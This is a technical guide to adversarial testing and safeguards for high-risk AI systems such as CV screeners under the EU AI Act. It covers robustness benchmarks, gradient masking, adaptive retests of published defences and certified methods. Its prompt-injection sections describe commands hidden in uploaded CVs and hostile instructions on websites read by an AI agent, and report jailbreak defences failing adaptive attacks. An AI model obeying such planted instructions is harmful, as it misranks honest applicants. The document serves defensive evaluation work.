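| Field | What the applicant can do | How the projection step treats it |
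|---|---|---|
| Age | Nothing, because the bank checks identity | Restores the original value |
| Income | Forge a payslip, at some cost and risk | Adds the cost to a running total |
| Number of bank accounts | Open or close accounts | Allows whole numbers only |
| Purpose of the loan | Pick anything on the list | Allows any listed value |

The limit on an attack is then a budget, such as €200 of effort to get a loan of €10,000. The fields must also be consistent with each other, since a 25-year-old cannot have worked for 20 years. Closing an account is not an attack if it actually makes the applicant a safer borrower.

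A tester can replace, add or delete a word in a text but cannot change a word by a small numerical amount such as 0.03. The tester may instead limit the number of changed words, require the same meaning or, most realistically for hidden text in a CV, require the same visible page. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable against language models and recommend searching directly among possible texts.

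### Standard attacks and the leaderboard

AutoAttack is a package of four attacks with fixed settings, published in 2020 so that researchers would not have to tune their own attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. A third searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model assign it to another category. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model, altering random square patches of the image and keeping the alterations that bring the model closer to an error. The model counts as robust on an image only if it withstands all four attacks.

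Testing with several attacks can reveal weaknesses that a single attack misses. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports tests of a face classifier with a defence meant to protect its training data. On 1,024 images with a perturbation limit of 0.031, the classifier's accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack, 16.9% under the boundary search and 0.9% under each of two versions of gradient descent. It classified no image correctly under all four attacks. A tester who had used only Square Attack would have reported that the model was highly robust.

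AutoAttack gives lower accuracy figures than a plain gradient test. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), "robust accuracy" first became popular as a name for accuracy under a fixed number of steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy of two products is therefore comparable only if both figures come from the same attack.

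RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, using fixed datasets and fixed limits on how much the attack can change each image. It excludes models that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these features can hinder gradient attacks without making the model robust. When someone has found a stronger attack on a model, RobustBench also lists the lower accuracy under that attack.

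*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains that AutoAttack does not suit every purpose because it reduces nearly all models without special training to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to tell apart. The paper also cites critics who say that the attack's altered images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. To tell such models apart, a provider can test them at several limits on the size of the alteration. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, gives results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

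### The best results so far

The highest recent figures come from three sources. RobustBench provides an undated ranking. Reznik and colleagues tested four of the strongest ImageNet models. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last stage of existing robust models and measured the result with an attack designed for that new stage. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in 10 and 100 categories. All limits are in the max norm:

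| Dataset and limit | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench, first place | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wang | 91.9% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench, first place | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wang | 73.6% | 43.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Reznik and colleagues, best of four | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang | 78.0% | 60.6% |

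The two ImageNet figures are too close to rank, because the first was measured on 1,000 photographs and has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. Wang's figures also need independent replication, because the same person designed the defence and the attack. Gains of two points have disappeared before, as with the model in second place for CIFAR-10, which scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, ahead of the leader, but only 73.10% once testers adapted the attack to its defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still calls that model the most robust because the study ranks by AutoAttack alone.

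Typical models are less robust than the leading ones. Across 186 models, Bunzel reports mean robust accuracy of 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on CIFAR-100, both at a limit of 8/255, and 46.7% on ImageNet at 4/255. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the mean on CIFAR-10 was 76.4%. The models' ordinary accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of the same or similar networks without adversarial training, depending on the dataset and limit.

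These figures help an assessor judge whether a provider's results are plausible. Under attack, the leading models still misclassify about a quarter of tiny images from just ten categories, so a provider that reports near-perfect robust accuracy on a harder task has probably run a weak test. The figures do not provide a pass mark for CV screeners or credit models, which have no equivalent rankings.

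A good score also covers only changes within the limit. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust models disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the models' two categories. Another 17 robust models, which had not been used to make the pictures, agreed with a given person 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, so the gap on ordinary photographs may be smaller. But even though these models were among the best at resisting changes of 4/255, they categorised unusual images differently from people.

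### How a weak test makes a bad defence look good

In the earlier example of a linear score with 1,000 inputs, an attacker can raise an applicant's score from 0.35 to 0.55, past the 0.5 mark. Changing one input by 0.02 moves the score by only 0.0002, which disappears if the provider rounds the score to two decimal places. The gradient is then zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow and the test finds no successful attacks. But changing all 1,000 inputs together still raises the score to 0.55, so rounding hides the weakness from the test without removing it.

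Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen by accident, because many useful components round, compress or add randomness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists it as one of three common pitfalls in evaluating defences, along with poor attack settings (such as too few steps) and too narrow a range of attacks.

Training can be too narrow in the same way. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports results for a model trained only against one-step attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The model had 84.89% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under AutoAttack.

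The choice of attack can affect the measured accuracy more than the limit on how much the attack may change the image. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying them. One attack left 69% accuracy at a limit of 8/255. A stronger attack from other researchers had left 42.15% at half that limit, 4/255. The original test of a well-known defence of this kind gave 70.64% on CIFAR-10, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later work found that its robustness had been overestimated.

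Strong tests of such defences take a lot of computation. One attack in *Keep It Real* ran for two days on two data-centre graphics processors. To limit the computation, *NADD* (2026) measured robust accuracy on 512 images. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is then about four percentage points either way, which is larger than many claimed improvements.

### Retesting published defences

In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the attack with knowledge of the particular defence. Two studies made this the expected standard. In one of them, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of each had claimed that it resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely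 and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples. The stronger of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

By 2020, nearly all new defences were published with tests using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from major conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below its published figure, without needing new technical tools. The original researchers had often reused an attack built for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which limits what a provider can prove by running AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks.

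Neither study used a random sample, so the totals do not give the failure rate of all defences. They do show that publication at a respected conference, or the word "adaptive" in a paper, is weak evidence that a defence works. Recent results fit this pattern:

- *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple image defences for AI agents that view web shops. Accuracy under attack fell from 40.0% to 8.3% for one defence and from 39.6% to 12.1% for another once the attacker knew the defence.
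- *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for systems that retrieve documents. It failed against an attacker who had only read its specification.
- *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tested a new defence with two adaptive attacks and used the more successful one for its main result. That is good practice, though two attacks are few.

A defence can also remain unbroken because nobody has tried hard to break it. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) identifies no published adaptive attack that has broken the two main diffusion-based defences for text, and describes this as work still to be done. A provider that uses one of these defences should describe it in its file as "not yet tested adaptively" rather than "unbroken".

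### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list results that should make a tester suspect the attack. Each contradicts something that must be true of a good search:

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a weak test |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | More steps should find at least as many failures, so the longer search is probably stuck. |
| Success does not rise with a larger limit | The larger set includes every change in the smaller one, and many more. |
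| Transferred or query-only attacks beat direct gradient attacks | A tester with the weights can do everything that the other attacker can. |
| Random changes find failures that the gradient attack misses | The gradient is not leading towards the failures. |
| An attack with no limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | The tester could replace the input with something entirely different. |

The last check is easy to run on a CV screener. With no limit on changes, the tester may replace a weak CV with the best one in the pool. If the replacement does not reach the top 50, something is wrong with the test.

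One old model on RobustBench, designed to mask gradients, shows the third sign. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% when testers added more runs, including 30 restarts of the query-only Square Attack. Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack for the same defence and reduced another model's accuracy to 0.16%.

A test can be weak even if it shows none of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues, who say their list may not cover every case. The malware study treats similar results across gradient and query attacks as a sign of genuine robustness. Such consistency makes masking less likely, but a better attack that nobody has tried could still succeed.

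### Measuring prompt injection

The draft CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity standard defines direct prompt injection, where the attacker puts instructions in their own input to the AI system, as well as indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are in a document or web page. If a chatbot interviews applicants, a command typed into the chat is direct, and a command hidden in an uploaded CV is indirect.

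Researchers divide the field slightly differently. Nasr and colleagues call an attack a jailbreak when users work against the intentions of the model's designer, and prompt injection when someone else works against the user. The typed command could therefore appear under either term in a research paper, so a provider should search for both when looking for relevant tests.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve a stated goal. Four choices determine what the number means.

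An attacker's goal against an AI agent may be to make it take an action the user did not request, such as sending an email. Against a CV screener, the goal is to get a weak CV into the top 50. A test that counts only whether the model repeats a planted phrase could miss a command that raises a score without other visible effects.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so some weak CVs will enter the top 50 without any attack. Suppose 3 of 300 weak CVs do so when the tester reruns them unchanged, and 18 do when the tester adds a hidden command. The provider should report both rates, 1% and 6%, and how well the system ranks honest CVs with its defences switched on.

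An attack that works only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The test report should therefore give both the success rate per attempt and the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Many developers test against a published list of attack texts, but a low attack success rate on a fixed list is little evidence that a system will withstand an attacker who adapts. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to retest 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates near zero were originally reported for the majority. For two of them, the rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. The 12 figures are not comparable with one another, because the researchers followed each defence's own test procedure. They also date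 from October 2025, so they do not show how the newest models perform.

Human attackers still belong in these tests. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. Programs are usually better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, but a provider testing a language model should budget for both automated and human attacks.

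Most hidden passages in real CVs contain no instruction, so the provider of a CV screener needs a separate test with hidden lists of skills, using the same goal and comparison.

### What a reportable result must state

The section on adversarial testing in the draft standard, clause 11.5, has four headings. A provider can already arrange its results under them. The contents below are suggestions rather than text from the draft:

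| Heading | What to state | Example for a CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| General requirements | The exact system tested, and the threshold set beforehand | Version 4.2 with its text extractor and hidden-text check. Fewer than 1% of weak CVs may enter the top 50, with 95% confidence. |
| Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | Attacks tried, attacks left out, and the reasons | Hidden skill lists, hidden commands and changes of wording. Physical attacks left out because the system has no camera. |
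| Test design and execution | How testers chose the cases, the limit, the number of attempts and restarts, the comparison runs, and the raw counts | 300 weak CVs drawn at random. Any change to the file that leaves the visible page and the real qualifications the same. 5,000 attempts per CV. 4 CVs entered the top 50, and none did so unaltered. |
| Attacker knowledge assumptions | Access to weights, scores or decisions, and knowledge of the defences | Testers saw scores but not weights. They knew how the hidden-text check works and designed attacks against it. |

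In this example, the attack succeeded with 4 of 300 CVs, a rate of 1.3% with a 95% upper bound of about 3%, so the screener fails its 1% threshold. The provider should also report how the number of successes grew with the number of attempts. If 1 CV entered the top 50 after 100 attempts, 2 after 1,000 and 4 after 5,000, the search was still finding new failures when it stopped. An attacker who made more attempts would probably succeed with more than 1.3% of CVs.

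## Choosing safeguards against adversarial inputs

Retests have defeated many published defences, and Principle 4 of the draft cybersecurity standard from CEN-CENELEC accepts that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk. A provider therefore needs several safeguards and a precise claim for each. The provider of a CV screener could arrange them by the five verbs in Article 15(5) of the AI Act:

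| Verb | Example | Main cost | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Give the model only text that is visible on the page | Reading errors on honest CVs | Text below a stated size or contrast does not reach the model |
| Detect | Flag accounts that upload many nearly identical CVs | False alarms and the time to check them | The share of test attacks flagged, at a stated false-alarm rate |
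| Respond | Withhold the score and send the CV to a recruiter | Slower decisions | How soon a flagged CV stops affecting the ranking |
| Resolve | Correct the weakness and rescore the vacancy | Engineering time and reopened decisions | The known attack no longer works on the new version |
| Control | Let the system recommend candidates but never reject them | Less automation | The most harm that a successful attack can do |

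Most research concerns prevention inside the model, where the main methods are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs) as a min-max problem:

min over w of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over d in S of L(w, x + d, y) ]

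Here w stands for the model's weights, d for a change to the input, S for the set of changes the attacker may make, and L for the loss. The inner part is the attacker's task of finding the most damaging change. The outer part is the developer's task of finding weights that keep the loss low even then. In practice, the developer does the following:

1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. For each one, use projected gradient descent to find a change in S that raises the loss.
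3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples, keeping the original correct answers.
4. Repeat with the next batch, searching afresh because the weights have changed.

Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten search steps per batch takes roughly 11 times as much computation as training without them. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

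Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with the same or a similar network without adversarial training, and found only two that were more accurate on ordinary images, each by about 0.4 percentage points. Papers seldom report this comparison. Without it, a buyer who sees that a robust model is 84% accurate on ordinary inputs cannot tell whether adversarial training reduced that accuracy by two points or ten. A provider should therefore report the robust model's accuracy alongside that of the same network with ordinary training.

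If the loss were low for every change in S, no permitted attack could succeed, but projected gradient descent may not find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 searches from random starting points on each of several images and reached very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack, and the result held up when Athalye and colleagues retested it. Stronger attacks have since found more failures in other networks, as AutoAttack did in the ImageNet test described earlier. Adversarial training therefore supports a claim about the attacks that testers tried, but does not prove that no other attack works.

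### Attacks outside the training set

The developer has to choose S before training, and an attacker may use a change outside it. A network trained against faint changes to every pixel has not been trained on images with a bright sticker covering one corner. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) says adversarial training performs poorly against attacks it did not include. The paper's alternative reconstructs each image before classification to remove the attacker's changes. The paper reports a 26.45% improvement in average robust accuracy over adversarial training across different limits on the attack.

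That result needs to be retested with a strong adaptive attack. The method runs an optimisation loop for every image, which is one of RobustBench's grounds for excluding a model. Lin and colleagues also argue that the method is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters, but many earlier defences looked strong because they were hard for existing attacks to break.

Developers can train against several kinds of attack at once. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that such methods usually assume the developer knows all the attacks in advance, and studies how to adapt a trained model when a new kind appears. Wider coverage can also lower robust accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) found this in experiments on small images when attacks covered three ways of measuring a change, though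 more training data still helped.

An adversarially trained model can even help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studied 36 models and found that adversarial images made on such models worked better against other models than images made on ordinary ones. A provider that runs transfer tests should therefore use an adversarially trained model to prepare some of the attacks.

For a CV screener, S might contain every change that leaves the visible page the same. The developer would add hidden skill lists and commands to training CVs and keep the CVs' original ranks. This could train the model to ignore commands, but it is less suitable for skill lists. A model that receives only extracted text cannot distinguish hidden skills from visible ones, so it would have to give both less weight.

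### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee by letting a model vote on many noisy copies of an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large the guarantee is. For an image, the method works like this:

1. Choose a noise level s, such as 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.
2. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s.
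3. Classify every copy. The most common answer becomes the system's answer.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p for the probability of that answer, at a confidence level such as 99.9%.
5. Convert p into a certified radius. If p is not above 50%, give no certificate.

The conversion is:

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a normal distribution lies below Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that also uses the probability of the second most common answer. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) derives the simpler version above, which never gives a larger radius than theirs.

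The guarantee holds because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and a small move can change only some of the votes. In the worst case, the probability of the leading answer falls like this:

| Size of the change (L2 norm) | Lowest possible probability of the leading answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

As long as the probability stays above 50%, no other answer can win the vote. The proof does not depend on the model's structure, so the method also works for very large networks.

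A radius of 0.64 is small for a whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.64/√150,528. This is about 0.0017, or 0.42 of one brightness level out of 255. Changing every value by 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, gives an L2 size of about 6.1, more than nine times the radius. The certificate does not cover that attack, though it does cover one that changes only one colour value by 160 levels.

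Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The last column converts each radius as above:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33 levels |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66 levels |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 levels |
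| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 levels |

These results date from 2019, so a provider should look for newer ones before rejecting the method. The trade-off remains, though, because more noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation to run. Even if 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the lower limit on that answer's probability is 93.3% at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 with noise of 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius can reach about 1.9, so a thousand times the computation makes the largest possible radius about two and a half times as large. The model normally needs training on noisy images as well. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing, which avoids training from scratch by removing noise before an existing classifier processes the image.

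Normally distributed noise of equal strength certifies robustness only to changes measured by their L2 size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes, as well as negative results on what smoothing can achieve. A certificate for a CV would have to count changed words rather than measure changes in brightness, and a hidden list of 200 words is a large change by that count.

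A provider that uses smoothing can claim, at the stated confidence level, that no change smaller than R alters the answer for a particular input, though that answer may still be wrong.

### Formal verification

Formal verification, the subject of Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, proves a property of a network by calculation instead of sampling. Cohen and colleagues divide the methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether any change to the input within a set limit alters the network's output. A conservative method either proves that no such change exists or is inconclusive.

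A conservative method can fail to certify a safe network. Suppose a network copies its input x into two neurons, a and b, and outputs a − b + 0.1, which is always 0.1. If x can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a simple conservative method records that range for each neuron separately. It then calculates that a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the output between −0.1 and 0.3. It cannot rule out a negative output because it does not track that a and b are always equal.

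Exact methods keep that information, but the computation they require can grow very fast. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on if it is positive. If the permitted change to the network's input could put each of 30 neurons in either state, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Good software can rule out many of them at once, but not always.

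Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs, and that those networks needed special training that limited what they could learn. Conservative methods could handle larger networks, but not ones large enough for ImageNet. These limits may have changed since, but the language model in a CV screener is far larger than the networks either kind of method could handle in 2019.

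Verification is most practical for small models and short lists of options. If a loan applicant can misstate only the purpose of the loan, from a list of 12, and the number of bank accounts, from 0 to 4, there are 60 combinations per applicant, and the provider can run them all. For the earlier linear score with 1,000 inputs, the best attack adds exactly 0.2, so no applicant with a score below 0.3 can reach the pass mark of 0.5. Both results are proofs because they cover every stated change. A provider choosing between a small model and a slightly more accurate large one should count easier verification as an advantage of the small one.

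A proof about the network does not cover the rest of the system. For example, if the text extractor passes on words that an attacker has hidden, the change to the network's input exceeds the limit assumed in the proof, so the proof is still valid but does not cover the attack.

### The controls in AESIA's Guide 11

AESIA's cybersecurity guide lists vulnerabilities to adversarial attack and suggests controls for each. Several of these controls come from research papers that made strong claims for them, and later researchers tested some of those claims.

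**Defensive distillation** trains a second model on the probabilities that a first model produces, such as "95% suitable", instead of on yes-or-no answers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked networks with and without distillation and succeeded every time on both. AESIA's glossary describes the distilled model as much more robust, but a provider should not claim any robustness based on distillation alone.

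Feature squeezing simplifies the input and compares the model's answers before and after. For instance, reducing 256 brightness levels to 8 puts levels 100 and 103 in the same group, which removes a faint change. If the answers differ a lot, the system treats the input as suspicious. The guide repeats the claim by feature squeezing's developers that it detects adversarial inputs with high accuracy and few false alarms. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can defeat it by searching for small changes that give the same wrong answer before and after simplification.

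A **detection subnetwork** is an extra network trained to recognise adversarial inputs. In the 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detection methods, including one of this kind. They added the detector to the attack's loss function, so the attack searched for changes to the input that fooled both the classifier and the detector. A provider can report how many known attacks its detector catches, but has to give a separate figure for attackers who know about the detector.

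**Input randomisation** changes each input at random, for example by resizing an image, so that the attacker cannot predict what the model will process. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one such defence to 0% by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the input. Randomised smoothing also changes inputs at random, but its guarantee comes from counting the model's predictions across many changed copies and holds even if the attacker knows the method.

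Feature denoising adds filters inside an image network to remove the noise that an attack creates in its intermediate calculations. Its developers reported their main gains for networks that also used adversarial training, so a provider needs to measure what the filters add to adversarial training alone. The guide's example applies the technique to a system that decides on applications for public aid, but that system takes tabular data, and a method designed for noise in images may do nothing to stop an attack that uses a false income figure.

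Adversarial training has the best record of these six controls. The guide recommends including known adversarial examples in the training set, but using a fixed collection is weaker than the min-max method because those examples may no longer fool the model after a few rounds of training, while new ones would. For text, AESIA suggests CAT-Gen, which generates varied adversarial texts for training.

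The guide also recommends obfuscation or masking to make a model harder to identify and exploit. Keeping the model's identity secret may delay a transfer attack. Masking its gradients hides weaknesses from the provider's own testers as well as from attackers, so the testers should switch the masking off.

### Layers and the state of the art

Imperfect controls are still worth listing. Many attackers use only published tools, and a cheap control that stops them is useful. The AI Act also calls for detection as well as prevention, and a detector that skilled attackers can evade can still warn the provider about less skilled ones. AESIA presents its list as one to adapt to the system's risks and does not claim that any single control is enough.

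The usual case for layering safeguards depends on the layers failing independently. If three independent layers each miss half of all attacks, only one attack in eight passes all three. But an attacker who knows the layers can search for an input that passes them all, and then this calculation no longer applies. He, Wei and colleagues tested combinations of weak defences and found that the combinations were not strong either. Layers are more likely to add protection if they rely on different information. For example, comparing a CV's text with its visible page does not depend on the language model's gradients.

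The "state of the art" in Article 8 of the Act includes published evidence that a technique fails, as well as the techniques that official guides and industry lists recommend. Such lists can include defences that researchers have already broken. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), for example, still names distillation, one such defence, next to adversarial training as a way to harden a model. A provider that cites the original paper on a defence but ignores the retest that broke it has not taken account of the state of the art.

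On that reading, a provider should be able to show that it considered adversarial training, and explain why if it did not use it. It should also be able to show that it tested each layer with adaptive attacks, alone and together with the others, and does not count layers that made no difference. For the attacks that still succeed, it should be able to show that it has safeguards outside the model. It is also useful to have one team attack each new version of the model with automated tests that the team keeps up to date, as in AESIA's aid example.

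The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), which analyses the original proposal for the Act, says a system may comply even if its model remains vulnerable, provided that safeguards outside the model reduce the risks effectively. But it warns that some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply. A provider in that position would have to narrow the system's use or keep it off the market.

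### Preventing attacks outside the model

The strongest preventive measure against hidden text is to keep it from reaching the model. The system can convert each page of a CV to an image, read the visible words with text-recognition software, and send only those words to the model. This removes white text on a white page, for example. It is better than asking the model to ignore hidden text because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

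Text-recognition software may read pale grey text that a recruiter would miss, so the provider still has to test it with text of different shades and sizes, and should set a minimum contrast. The software will also misread some honest applicants' CVs. If it gets one word in 100 wrong, a 500-word CV will contain about five errors. Text recognition does not stop applicants from lying in visible text, although a recruiter can question those claims.

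AESIA recommends two other forms of input validation: removing noise and rejecting values outside the expected range. Rejecting values works well for a form that accepts only certain numbers or options, but a false value inside the permitted range will pass.

Access control limits who can study the system. AESIA advises giving each person only the access they need, never allowing anonymous access by the deployer's staff, and opening direct input to the public only if strictly necessary. A CV screener has to accept public uploads, but the provider can restrict who sees the scores. The provider could also check who is behind each new employer account before activating it, which makes it harder for a CV-writing service to buy one for testing. This check would slow sales, and a determined service could still work with a real employer.

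Query limits slow an attacker's search for an input that fools the system. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA recommend limiting both the rate and the total number of queries per user. Neither limit stops an attacker who uses many accounts or prepares the attack on another model. The provider can also return less detail, such as "shortlisted" instead of a score to four decimal places. This gives the attacker less guidance, but it also gives recruiters less information for checking the system's recommendations.

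### Detecting attacks

A query attack submits many similar inputs, so it shows up in the records. AESIA recommends keeping a history of inputs, checking it for extremely similar ones, and escalating the response from recording to notification to blocking. The system should block an account that uploads 500 versions of one CV, but not an applicant who corrects a typing error and uploads the CV again. The provider also needs to compare inputs across accounts, since an attacker can spread the queries over many of them.

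The guide also suggests alerts when the model has low confidence or an input looks unusual. These alerts can catch careless attacks and ordinary errors, but they are weak against a careful attacker because adversarial inputs can produce high confidence, as they did in the tests by Goodfellow and colleagues.

When attacks are rare, false alarms account for much of the burden of using a detector. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 CVs submitted for a vacancy contain hidden text, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 manipulated CVs and 99 legitimate ones. If each check takes three minutes, a recruiter needs about nine and a half hours to review them. Rejecting flagged CVs automatically would save that time but exclude 99 honest applicants.

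### Responding to an attack and resolving it

The response to a suspected attack should keep it from affecting decisions while someone investigates. For a single CV, the system can withhold the score and prompt a recruiter to read the visible page. For an attack on many vacancies, the provider may have to stop the automated ranking. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA recommend planning a "degraded mode" in which the service continues without AI.

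The fallback mode has to be realistic. Recruiters would need 500 hours to read 10,000 CVs at three minutes each. A keyword filter would be a poor fallback, because a hidden list of skills works on that too. The employer could instead extend the deadline, or have recruiters read CVs in batches and postpone the final selection.

To resolve an attack, the provider removes the weakness and repairs the consequences. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's checklist includes isolating affected models, changing access credentials, cleaning data and retraining, verifying the model before it returns to service, and repeating the attack to confirm that it no longer works. Some of these steps matter mainly when someone has altered the model or its data, which an applicant who submits a manipulated CV has not done.

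For the same reason, rollback (returning to an earlier version) helps only if a recent update introduced the weakness, for example by replacing the text extractor with one that no longer removes hidden words. If every version has the weakness, the earlier version is just as easy to attack. The provider should therefore run the successful attack on the earlier version before switching back.

Fixing the software does not help the applicants who already lost their places in the top 50. The provider needs to keep enough information to identify the affected vacancies, rescore the CVs and tell the employer which candidates should have appeared there. If the provider says it has resolved the attack, it should account for those applicants as well as the new version.

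### Controlling the damage

Limiting permissions reduces the harm a successful attack can do. If the AI agent from the earlier example can send emails and change the ranking as well as read candidates' websites, a hostile instruction on one website could make it do both. If it can only write a note for the recruiter, the worst direct result is a false note. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA recommend regularly reviewing the rights that generative AI tools have in business applications, since permissions granted for one task often remain after the task ends.

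The same principle applies to a screener that cannot take any actions. If the language model receives 20 CVs in one prompt, a command in one of them can lower the scores of the other 19. If the system scores each CV in a separate session, a command can affect only the score of the CV that contains it. Separate sessions take more computation and make candidates harder to compare directly, but the provider can enforce the separation in ordinary software and check it by inspection.

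Human review can also limit the harm, depending on what the reviewer sees. A recruiter who sees only a score and a summary written by the attacked model is unlikely to notice the manipulation, but one who reads the original CV may ask why a candidate with two years of experience ranks third. Reviewing the top 50 will still miss an honest applicant whom manipulation pushed into 51st place, so recruiters should also read a random sample of lower-ranked CVs.

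## Testing for changed conditions before release

A CV screener can also fail on honest applicants who differ from the people in its training data. Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design for consistent performance, so they have to look for such failures before release. At that point they have no data on future applicants, and the most common kind of test cannot find these failures.

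### Why a random test set misses distribution shift

Developers usually shuffle their data, train on most of it and test on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so the test estimates how often the system errs under the conditions in which the data was collected. A larger test set makes that estimate more precise but doesn't show how the system performs under new conditions. For example, if job applicants in 2028 differ from those in 2026, testing a CV screener on more CVs from 2026 won't show how it ranks the 2028 applicants.

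Shuffling can also make a test too easy. If someone applied for three vacancies, two of their CVs may end up in the training data and the third in the test. *TabReD* (2024) compares shuffled tests with tests on later data, using tables of business records. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, outperformed other methods by less on later data than in the shuffled tests, possibly because it had relied on similarities between records from the same period. A shuffled test can therefore overstate a model's accuracy and favour the wrong model.

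*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with real distribution shifts. In one of them, a model has to recognise tumours in small images of lymph-node tissue. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports 302,436 training images from 30 slides at three hospitals, 33,560 test images from the same slides, and 85,054 test images from ten slides at another hospital. Accuracy was 93.2% on the familiar slides and 70.3% at the new hospital. Some of that gap may come from the new slides rather than the new hospital, because the first test included no new patients.

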